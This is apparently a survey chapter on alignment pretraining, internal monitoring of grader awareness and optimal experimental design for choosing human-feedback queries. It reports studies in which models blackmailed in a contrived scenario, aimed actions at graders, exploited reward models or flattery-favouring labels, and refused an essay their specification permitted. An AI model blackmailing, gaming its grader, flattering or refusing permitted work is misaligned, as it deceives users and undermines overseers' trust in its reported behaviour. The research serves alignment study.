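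Pretraining can also shift a model's later behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs became better behaved, while documents about misbehaving AIs had the opposite effect. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether this would work in a model closer to a commercial one. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

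On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from a textbook. The versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same in five of the seven conversational evaluations. In the other two, the version trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, and the version trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models had to act on their own, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

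Both sets of documents improved some scores compared with no documents. The researchers suggest that merely drawing attention to alignment may have helped, however the AIs in the stories behaved.

This is evidence against relying on one kind of story to shape behaviour in situations far from those in the stories, but it is weaker evidence against pretraining as a whole. The researchers used a single dataset of about 340 million tokens and added it late, and they note that earlier or different material might work better. They also left out safety training, which could have strengthened or interfered with the effect. A version that scored well might also only have become better at recognising tests.

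When training data leaves a model's behaviour open, the model can also acquire traits that nobody chose. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied versions of Google's Gemini that had learned to imitate responses written by another model, the teacher. They tried to eliminate several unwanted traits, including blackmail in a contrived scenario, by removing examples from the training data. For small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses eliminated the blackmail, but leaving out the same prompts did not. The trait came largely from the teacher, and the researchers don't know which features of the remaining data caused it.

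A more general reason for doubt is that simplicity may help capability much more than it helps intended values. Almost any training rewards competence. A model that reasons better will score better at mathematics, programming and conversation even if some of the labels are wrong, and exploiting a wrong label may also take skill. Intended values lack this advantage. If labellers reliably prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, a model that has learned when to flatter will beat a model with exactly the intended values in those comparisons, so the simplest policy that fits the labels well is not the one the developers wanted.

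Mistakes in competence also tend to produce errors that the model can notice. A model that has learned a wrong conversion between miles and kilometres will get inconsistent distances, and it can look for the cause. But if it has learned to value praise alongside honesty, no calculation will fail, and it would judge any change to its values by the values it already has.

The point about flattery depends on the reward being wrong, so better labels would weaken it. It also depends on the errors being consistent, because a model cannot learn a rule from scattered mistakes. If graders consistently favour flattery, the model can learn to flatter, or learn the broader rule "do what the grader likes", which covers every consistent bias.

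Even with perfect labels, a model's values would have no automatic source of correction. This does not mean that they will get worse, since developers can correct them as long as they notice the mistakes and can retrain the model. A model that cared about its developers' intentions might even report a conflict with those intentions as a fault, though training would first have to produce that concern.

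The reply explains fairly well why models usually behave sensibly in situations that resemble their training. It is much less reassuring about situations unlike their training, where OpenAI's midtraining had little consistent effect. Its successes with rewarded behaviour extended further, but researchers measured them with behavioural tests, which a reward-seeker might also pass.

### Evidence from inside the model

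In the earlier example of the heated room, a meter on the heater would reveal its efficiency, which temperature records alone could not. Santos-Grueiro similarly proposes recording a language model's internal activity along with its replies. This can distinguish two models that give the same replies but compute them in systematically different ways.

Højmark and colleagues report results from Anthropic, where a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These included episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Researchers also used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) on Claude Fable 5. They found that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from others, and that this distinction grew during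 training.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a probe's reading, because a network can contain information that it never uses. But Højmark and colleagues point out that these results concern awareness of the grader, and a model could be aware of the grader and still ignore the grader's preferences.

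A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity but less complete. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

None of these methods can yet certify a model. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools for interpreting networks give reliable guarantees, and considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to dependable good behaviour rather than a superficial rule. Armstrong's point about labels applies here too, since a full record of a network's activity has no labels showing which part represents its goals. Researchers can check their tools on models deliberately trained to please a known party, as Højmark and colleagues did with their behavioural measure. But whether a probe that works on those models also works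 on a model with unknown aims depends on how well the known cases cover the unknown one.

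## Choosing queries by optimal experimental design

An extra label is most useful when it measures something that earlier labels left uncertain. Statisticians call the theory of choosing measurements on this principle optimal experimental design. In feedback training, developers can use it to estimate how much a comparison would reveal before anyone answers it. The theory mostly concerns the reward function, so a policy trained on well-chosen labels may still behave unexpectedly in new situations.

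### How much one comparison can reveal

Suppose again that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The two rewards in a pair then differ by w·z, where w contains the weights and z is the difference in features. Let p be the chance that a labeller chooses the first response under the Bradley–Terry model, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The logarithm of the probability of their answer is

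y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to w simplifies to (y − p)z, because p grows at the rate p(1 − p) as w·z increases. Each answer therefore moves the fitted weights along z, and a surprising answer moves them further than an expected one.

Fisher information is the average outer product of this slope with itself. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so one comparison contributes

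I = p(1 − p)zzᵀ

The information from independent answers adds up to a matrix M, which is the earlier matrix Σ with each comparison weighted by p(1 − p) and the sum not divided by n. When labels are plentiful, the inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the fitted weights. For example, a weight with an information of 25, measured independently of the others, has a standard error of about 1/√25, or 0.2. If M has no inverse, the labels give no information about at least one direction.

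In their survey, Liu and colleagues point out that an informative comparison needs a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. These requirements often conflict. Suppose two responses differ only in accuracy, and each step of accuracy is worth 1:

| Difference in accuracy | Share choosing the better response | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
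| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Labels are mostly noise when two responses differ only slightly in accuracy. If the difference is very large, everyone chooses the more accurate response, which shows that people value accuracy but not how much. The most informative comparison is in between, where about 92% of people choose the more accurate response.

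Developers can partly avoid this conflict by pairing responses whose advantages cancel out. For example, a long, vague answer and a short, accurate one may have similar rewards even though they differ greatly in length and accuracy. Developers can use people's choices between them to measure how people trade length against accuracy, which they could not do if the longer response in every pair were also the more accurate one.

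The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, though. It favours close decisions, and these may be the ones where people have no settled preference and the wording of the question affects the answer. A query can have high Fisher information under the model but produce a label that is weak evidence of what people prefer.

### Scoring a whole set of queries

Statisticians compare two sets of queries by reducing M to a single number. The weights that fit the labels reasonably well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and each common criterion minimizes a different measure of its size.

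| Criterion | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maximise det M | Makes the ellipsoid's volume as small as possible |
| E | Maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M | Makes the ellipsoid's longest axis as short as possible |
| G | Minimise the largest zᵀM⁻¹z over all candidate pairs | Makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible |

The D criterion measures proportional gains, so doubling the information in one direction counts the same whichever direction it is. Its ranking of designs also doesn't depend on units, because measuring length in words instead of pages multiplies every determinant by the same factor. The same change of units can alter which design ranks first under the E criterion.

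In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the D and G criteria lead to the same designs. Their theorem is about linear regression, but it carries over to comparisons if each feature difference is first multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). Call the result x, and let M now be the average of xxᵀ over the queries. Kim and colleagues state the theorem as three equivalent conditions on a design:

- it maximises det M;
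- it minimises the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x among all the candidates;
- that largest value equals d, the number of weights.

*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains that the theorem connects precision about a system's parameters with precision about its future outputs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the theorem also lets us check a proposed design quickly, without comparing it with every alternative. We calculate xᵀM⁻¹x for each candidate query. If no value exceeds d, the design is optimal, and if one does, asking that query more often would improve the design.

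The theorem requires candidates that vary in every direction. It also treats a design as a set of proportions, which developers have to round to whole numbers of queries.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to rankings of several responses. They also showed that, however many candidate queries there are, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 of them, where d is the number of weights. The limit is three queries for two weights and about 8.4 million for a reward model with 4,096 features.

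### Moving queries in the four-response example

In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, nearly all the labels compared A with B, and one unlucky label on B and C could ruin the policy. Suppose there are 100 queries. Each query comparing A with B measures only the second weight and contributes 0.249 to the information, while each query comparing B with C measures only the first and contributes 0.197.

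| Queries | Information on first weight | Information on second weight | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of A and B, 1 of B and C | 0.20 | 24.7 | 4.9 |
| 50 of A and B, 50 of B and C | 9.8 | 12.5 | 123 |
| 50 of A and C, 50 of B and D | 19.6 | 19.6 | 385 |

Moving 49 queries multiplies the information on the first weight by 50 and halves that on the second, so the determinant becomes about 25 times as large. The standard error of the first weight falls from roughly 2.3 to 0.32, and that of the second rises only from 0.20 to 0.28. The chance that most labels on B and C favour the worse response drops from 27% to about one in 7,000.

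The average loss of a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls from about 0.3 to 0.04. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from choosing C over D, whose rewards differ by only 0.1.

With the even split, xᵀM⁻¹x equals 2, the number of weights, for both pairs, so no other division of the queries between them gives a larger determinant. Under the E criterion, the best division would have 56 comparisons of B and C, because each one contributes slightly less information than a comparison of the other pair.

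Other pairs of the same four responses do better. Under the even split, comparing A with C has a value of 3.7, well above 2. A and C differ in both features, as do B and D, so every label on these pairs gives information about both weights. The last row of the table shows the result of dividing the queries equally between these two pairs. All six pairs then have values of 2 or less, so by the theorem this design is optimal for these responses.

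None of the four responses has the third feature, so no split gives any information about the third weight. The determinant for all three weights is zero, so the figures above cover only the first two. Each comparison of C with the earlier response E, which has the feature, would add about 0.21 to the information about the third weight.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* recommends generating many responses to each prompt and sending only selected pairs to labellers, because generating responses costs far less than having people judge them.

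### A step-by-step selection algorithm

A pool of 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each contains 120,000 pairs, far too many to try every possible selection. Developers can instead choose one pair at a time. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, gives a formula that makes this fast. A typical procedure is:

1. Make a first guess at the weights, and set M to λI, the small term from the earlier error bound, so that it has an inverse before there are any labels.
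2. For each candidate pair, calculate the feature difference z and the predicted choice rate p.
3. Score the pair by log(1 + p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z), which is exactly how much the query would add to the logarithm of det M.
4. Put the pair with the highest score in the batch, and add p(1 − p)zzᵀ to M.
5. Repeat the scoring and selection until the batch is full.
6. Collect the labels, refit the weights, recalculate the choice rates and start the next batch.

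A batch can be chosen before any of its labels are collected, because a query's Fisher information does not depend on which answer people give. After the 99 comparisons of A and B and the single comparison of B and C, another query about A and B would raise the determinant by 1%, while another about B and C would double it. Once a batch covers one direction, M⁻¹ becomes small in that direction, so similar pairs get lower scores.

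Repeatedly choosing the best next query does not always produce the best batch. But Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) note in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, under a condition on λ, a standard theorem guarantees that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain in log det M.

The procedure is circular because the choice rates depend on the weights that the labels are used to estimate. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the factor p(1 − p), which lets them plan every query in advance. This makes little difference in the four-response example, where the factor only ranges from 0.19 to 0.25. The error is larger when some choices are almost certain. For a pair whose rewards differ by 5, treating the factor as 0.25 overstates the information almost fortyfold.

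*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* uses the starting model as its first guess and proves that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the ideal policy is close enough to that model. In its simulations, designs based on this guess did about as well as designs based on the true weights.

For large networks, developers usually apply these formulas only to the last layer's features, which they treat as fixed. The calculation therefore cannot correct for a network that gives dissimilar situations similar features.

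### Precise weights, correct rankings or a good policy?

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the D and G criteria are poorly suited to preference learning. Both account for the uncertainty in a reward difference but not for its distance from zero. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, a large uncertainty may not matter when the difference is far from zero.

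Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The G criterion gives priority to the pair with the wider interval, even though its better response is already clear. The other interval contains zero, so the better response could still be either one. Zhao and Jun measure the uncertainty that remains about the order by

width of the interval on each side − size of the estimated difference

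This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so their greedy rule chooses the second. They also give a full design, which minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z/(w·z)² over all pairs. Dividing by the squared reward difference assigns more labels to pairs with similar rewards.

They illustrate the benefit with d unrelated pairs. The rewards differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by a small amount ε. A rule based on uncertainty alone divides labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total is proportional to d/ε². Their greedy rule needs a total proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

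Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs to rank every pair correctly. The main term in the number of labels their full algorithm needs matches this bound up to logarithms and a factor that grows with the largest reward difference. However, the algorithm has practical drawbacks. Its proof requires a known lower limit on p(1 − p), and it repeats all the chosen queries at the end because the guarantee does not hold for labels that influenced which queries came next.

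A policy may not need every pair in the right order. In the four-response example, the rewards of A and B differ by only 0.1, so determining their order takes about 79 times as many labels as determining that of B and C. If only these two pairs are available, Zhao and Jun's design would put almost 99% of the queries on A and B, nearly the split that ruined the policy.

That split works when there are enough labels. About 1,500 labels comparing A with B and 20 comparing B with C would determine both orders with 95% confidence. With only 100 labels, the same proportions leave just one for B and C, the comparison that matters most. The greedy rule is safer because it keeps querying B and C until their order is clear. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 10 of its first 100 queries would compare B and C.

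*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* instead aims directly at the final policy. It proves upper and lower bounds on the loss of a policy trained with DPO, and both are proportional to

trace(FΣ⁻¹)/n

where F describes how much the features vary among the ideal policy's own responses. An error in the weights therefore counts only in directions where the policy has a real choice to make. The table compares the designs for the four-response example, assuming that the starting model writes each response equally often:

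| Aim | Share of queries on B and C |
|---|---|
| Most precise weights overall (D) | 50% |
| Most precise worst direction (E) | 56% |
| Best policy, with β at 1 | 47% |
| Best policy, with β at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Correct order within both pairs | 1.3% |

With β at 0.1, the ideal policy almost never writes A or B, so the formula assigns hardly any value to knowing how bad they are. But developers can't know that A and B are bad until they have measured the first weight. The guarantee applies once there are enough labels to bring the estimate near the truth, and 100 labels in these proportions would not reliably do that. Developers would therefore have to calculate the design from the starting model, which gives an even split and avoids the danger in this case.

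A broad design is therefore sensible at first, and a specialised one becomes safer as the estimates improve. Zhao and Jun's full algorithm starts with a G-optimal batch, then concentrates on close decisions.

### Choosing who answers, and what they see

Queries about tax law tell developers more if the labeller understands tax law. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the query and the labeller together. They give each labeller a reliability s for each subject, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The information from a comparison becomes

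I = s²p(1 − p)zzᵀ

For a reward difference of 1 and a single feature that differs by 1, a labeller with a reliability of 0.5 contributes 0.06, and one with a reliability of 2 contributes 0.42, seven times as much. A labeller with a reliability of 5 contributes only 0.17, because their answer is almost certain in advance. They would be more useful on a query whose options are closer in reward. The algorithm looks for the query and labeller that together raise the determinant most, and its estimates provably become as precise as the D criterion allows as labels accumulate.

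The proof assumes that each labeller's reliability is known, though developers can estimate it from earlier labels. It also assumes that all labellers share one reward function and differ only in how consistently they follow it. If some labellers want something else, the method could misclassify them as unreliable because they disagree, and stop selecting them.

In tasks with many steps, developers cannot write down the behaviour they want people to compare, so an agent has to produce it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues repeatedly draw a plausible reward function at random, train a policy for it, and pair that policy's behaviour with that of a comparison policy. They store these pairs without labels until labelling them all would increase the determinant by a set factor. A greedy D-optimal search then picks the pairs to label, and stops early if it reaches the determinant that labelling the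 whole batch would have given.

The experiments used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a program standing in for the labellers. All the versions did about as well as training on the true reward, and the one with optimal design needed far fewer labels. Earlier work had shown that no such saving is possible in the worst case, where the number of labels must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds to keep the total loss from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

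*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) optimises the policies that generate pairs instead of choosing among recorded ones. It proves that this search can find the best solution when the possible situations and actions can be listed in a table.

### Asking where the models disagree

The Fisher information depends on one estimate of the weights. A Bayesian method works with many possible reward functions, each with a probability, and chooses the query whose answer should reduce the uncertainty among them most. Stanford's course gives the expected gain as

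gain = H(y) − average over r of H(y | r)

Here H measures the unpredictability of the answer y in bits, and r is a possible reward function. The gain is large when each reward function predicts one answer with high probability, but the predicted answer differs between reward functions.

Suppose developers consider two reward functions equally likely, one that favours refusing borderline requests and one that favours answering them. If people compare two almost identical refusals, the predicted chance of choosing either one is 50% under both functions. Their choice is unpredictable, but it gives no evidence about which function is correct, so the gain is zero. If people instead compare a refusal with an answer, the predicted chance of choosing the refusal is 90% under one function and 10% under the other. The average is again 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits. A rule that selected queries only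 by how close the average prediction was to 50% would rank these two queries equally.

A large network can represent too many reward functions to track in practice. Researchers often instead train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. This method requires no list of features, and it concentrates new labels where the existing labels still allow the models to disagree.

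The method fails when all the models make the same mistake. In the four-response example, five reward models might all start with the third weight at zero. No label affects that weight, so all five give response E a reward of 0, although its true reward is 0.9. They agree that E and C are equally good, so the method never selects that pair for labelling. Starting the models from different random values would reveal the problem. The matrix M would also reveal it, because it shows zero information about the third feature however much the models agree.

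Reward models that learn their own features can also share mistakes, as they did with lists in the earlier Google experiments. The Bayesian calculation has the same weakness if every reward function it includes shares the error. Developers can protect against this by reserving some queries for random pairs and for cases written by people to look for gaps.

### How much can careful choice gain?

*High Effort, Low Gain*, which appeared in 2025, examines this question for linear dynamical systems. The engineer has a finite list of possible systems, knows that one of them is correct, and can choose inputs up to a limit on their average power. *High Effort, Low Gain* proves that no reliable method can identify the correct system with an error probability of δ until, for every rival system,

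expected total squared difference in predictions ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ))

with the differences measured relative to the noise. The threshold is about 4.2 for 95% confidence and 7.5 for 99%. A designed input can reach it sooner by concentrating its power where the predictions of the remaining candidates differ most.

For a single rival system, how much chosen inputs can improve on random ones depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix that shows how strongly each pattern of inputs separates the two systems. The best input achieves the largest eigenvalue and random inputs achieve the average, so random inputs are optimal if the eigenvalues are all equal.

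In the paper's example, two systems with one input differ in a single number, and random inputs work as well as any others. If the systems also have nine other inputs that affect only parts the engineer already understands, random inputs waste nine-tenths of their power. The designed input puts all its power into the first input and does ten times as well, not counting any help from the noise.

Simulations showed the same contrast. With four candidate systems that differed in a few specific ways, designed inputs identified the correct one much faster than random inputs. The advantage was much smaller with 20 rivals generated at random around the true system. In both cases the algorithm planned each stage as if its current guess were correct. With the 20 random rivals, it did about as well as a version given the true system in advance.

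The bounds do not apply directly to human feedback, but similar reasoning does. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a pool in which every query but one measures the same difference. If developers draw 1,000 queries at random from such a pool of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that they never ask the exceptional one, whereas with a designed set they would ask it often.

The four-response example is near the other extreme. Drawing the six possible pairs at random gives a determinant of about 195 after 100 queries, compared with 385 for the best design. Random choice would therefore need about 40% more labels to match the best design, a modest increase given that it requires no estimates in advance. Most of the improvement over the original 99-to-1 split comes from asking about all the pairs.

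Preference datasets rarely contain pairs drawn evenly from the candidate responses, because the responses come from a model that strongly favours some over others. In simulations from *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, drawing responses in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did much worse than choosing evenly among the candidates. When the probabilities were very uneven and the rewards were close together, extra labels hardly improved the policy.

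Control engineers can also apply any input within the power limit, while developers can choose only among the queries they have thought of and the responses their models can produce.

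## What chosen queries have achieved in practice

Trials on language models have given conflicting results. In some, a small number of chosen queries did as well as ten times as many ordinary ones, while in others random queries did as well as chosen ones or better. Researchers usually had a program answer the queries in place of people so that they could afford to repeat the training many times.

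### A trial in which random selection held its own

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of up to seven billion parameters by DPO, using labels collected during training. At each step the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a judge labelled some of the pairs. One group of models received labels on random pairs. For the other group, an active method first picked the prompts where the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs that the model's own implied rewards separated most. Both groups received the same number of labels. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and the judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

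The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how the model's average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With GPT-5 as judge, the largest model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones, which is no better than before training. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

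The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver, a reward model built for safety, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by 9.55 percentage points on average over three runs, while active selection raised it by 0.06. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would produce these figures. Active selection may have prevented an occasional large drop, but three runs are too few to rule out luck.

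On instruction following, by contrast, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.42 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.11 with random ones when DeBERTa was the judge. When Skywork, a stronger reward model, judged the same task, two other models lost more than nine points under both methods. Oh and colleagues' results show that active selection is an unreliable way to steady training in fragile cases, although they suggest that it may do so.

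The trial included no model above seven billion parameters and tested only one active method on only two source datasets. The choice of judge also affected the results in ways that the researchers say need more study. They think stronger pretraining may leave even less for selection to improve, but they don't rule out that much larger models behave differently.

### Trials in which selection helped

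In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) chose 50 pairs per round from a pool of 3,000. Their method resembles the Fisher information calculation but uses the model's gradients instead of fixed features. They tested it on three models of two to seven billion parameters, which wrote either summaries or long answers to questions. Reward models trained on human choices supplied the labels and scored the results.

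Models trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs from two earlier active methods, although in one comparison all the methods performed about equally. One of the earlier methods did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Oh and colleagues adapted their active method from that one, so the two papers largely agree about it. Lin and colleagues explain that the method selects pairs with a large predicted difference in reward. Early in training, many of these predictions are wrong and labels correct them, but later the model already ranks such pairs correctly and learns little from their labels.

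Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on reward models. They kept the features of a small Gemma model fixed, trained only the final layer on human-labelled pairs from Anthropic, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Training on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than training on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. With D-optimal selection, predictions improved quickly and then stalled. Picking the closest decisions gave slow improvement at first but nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

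Each trained reward model then chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the greedy rule's choices than to those of any of the five rivals. Some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a reward model improved in this way would improve a policy.

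The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels by ordinary RLHF. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the outcome of every possible comparison, and the judge labelled the pair for which the predictions differed most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

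Choosing which pairs to label explains only part of this tenfold reduction in labels. The ordinary method used responses from the starting model throughout, and switching to fresh labels on random pairs already improved on it considerably. Choosing the pairs then improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

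### Why the results differ

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the same pool, to which 30 language models had contributed responses. A language model judged the pairs, and the researchers used each resulting dataset to train both a policy, by DPO, and a reward model. The table shows the average gains over the starting model, in points out of 100, for five of the rules:

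| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are both probably among the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably among the best, one among the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Uncertain pairs trained a reward model about as well as random pairs did, but produced a worse policy when used with DPO. DPO learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response, and two similarly good responses offer little contrast. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large differences in quality outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. A query can therefore be informative about the reward function without being useful for training the policy. The training method also matters, since random pairs worked much better with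 two alternatives to DPO when there were enough pairs.

This doesn't fully explain the negative result, because Oh and colleagues' active method also looked for large differences. But the method relied on the trained model's own implied rewards, and all the candidates came from that one model. One model's responses to a prompt vary less in quality than those of thirty models of varying ability, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. This explanation is plausible but not established.

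The number of labels probably matters as well. Lin and colleagues collected 50 labels at a time, while Oh and colleagues drew on 10,000 prompts per task, enough for random selection to cover every common kind of difference. Results may also be weak because a selection rule reduces uncertainty about situations a good policy would never reach. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) argues from an error bound that labels should go to the situations the best policy would visit. That policy is unknown, so the method looks for uncertain situations that can lead to others that currently seem valuable.

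### What a win rate leaves untested

Most of these trials tested the models on prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. Asghari and colleagues, for example, set aside 1,000 of their 202,000 prompts for testing. Such a test shows how efficiently a method learns what the prompts commonly measure, but it gives little evidence of whether the method has closed a gap.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 involves a kind of decision that the labels don't settle. A method that went from always losing to always winning on these prompts would raise the overall win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the gain would be too small to detect. If the test prompts didn't include that kind of decision, the win rate wouldn't change.

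A model's win rate can rise even as its responses become useless. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's sampled responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

A more revealing trial would deliberately create gaps in the pool of queries and test which methods close them. Researchers could pick ten kinds of situation, such as handling a company's email or advising someone in a medical emergency. Five would be rare, each making up about one in 1,000 queries, and the other five would be removed completely. People who could see everything relevant would judge responses in all ten kinds of situation, and the researchers would keep these judgements for the final test.

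They would then train several models on random queries, several on chosen queries and several on newly written ones, giving each model the same number of labels. The people designing the selection methods would not know which situations were rare or missing. A given rare situation has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 random queries, so a good selection rule should have a clear advantage in rare situations. It should have no advantage in the five missing situations, unless labels on other subjects happen to carry over to them.

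The trial would report the errors in each situation separately, because an average would hide the worst situation. It would also test the reward model and the policy separately, since correcting one may not correct the other. Distinguishing a misconduct rate of 5% from one of 1% takes about 300 test conversations per method, and more if repeated training runs vary as much as those of Oh and colleagues. This takes far more resources than measuring a win rate, but a large laboratory could easily run it.

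### Writing new queries

The trials above selected from existing prompts, and from responses that models had already written. Another approach is to write new queries. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) is an early example for agents that act in steps. The method uses a learned model of the environment to generate behaviour that the agent has never shown, which a person then rates. The reward model can therefore learn which states are unsafe before the agent enters them. The method also worked better than earlier ones in environments with different starting states, and this comparison is closer to a test of a gap than a win rate is.

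In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. They found that several leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. After they added about 1,000 such responses to a reward model's training data, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit that reward model.

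Nobody labelled these responses. The researchers instead assumed that each was worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt, which was reasonable for the failures they found. In a test where they knew the true rewards, disagreement between the reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the quality of the generated responses, but only −0.05 with the quality of ordinary ones. Strong disagreement is therefore a good guide to where reward models fail, but mild disagreement gives almost no information about quality.

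Researchers have also used disagreement to find unclear passages in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model rated on a seven-point scale how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

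The researchers then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. All five answers broke the specification or were doubtful in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the specification, which required models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid enabling harm, so both helping and refusing could break a rule.

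Searching for requests on which models disagree can miss cases where they all depart from the specification in the same way. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the specification as allowing a model to present any side of a debate. The collection also contains too few requests that pose real biological or chemical risks, because the models that generated the requests refused to write many dangerous ones.

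Finding an unclear passage doesn't settle what it should mean. The three models that checked compliance with OpenAI's specification agreed with one another on only 68–77% of answers, mostly because they interpreted its principles differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes much more detailed rules for labelling harmful conversations. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times when applying them to real chats, often about role-play involving real people.

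### Training on the cases found

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, went on to train a model on generated dilemmas. They gave the open model Qwen 3.6-27B a specification, and it wrote 7,137 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were closely matched except for one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether somebody had authorised an action. Such pairs help separate features that usually vary together, because little else could explain why the right answers differ. The model kept a pair only if it failed at least one of its prompts. It also wrote the marking criteria and graded its own answers.

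Training on the best answers reduced misconduct from 79.1% to 3.8% in a set of tests that includes the blackmail scenario. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using software tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. The training used single chat replies, while in these tests the model acted over many turns, so the improvement carried over to situations quite unlike the training data.

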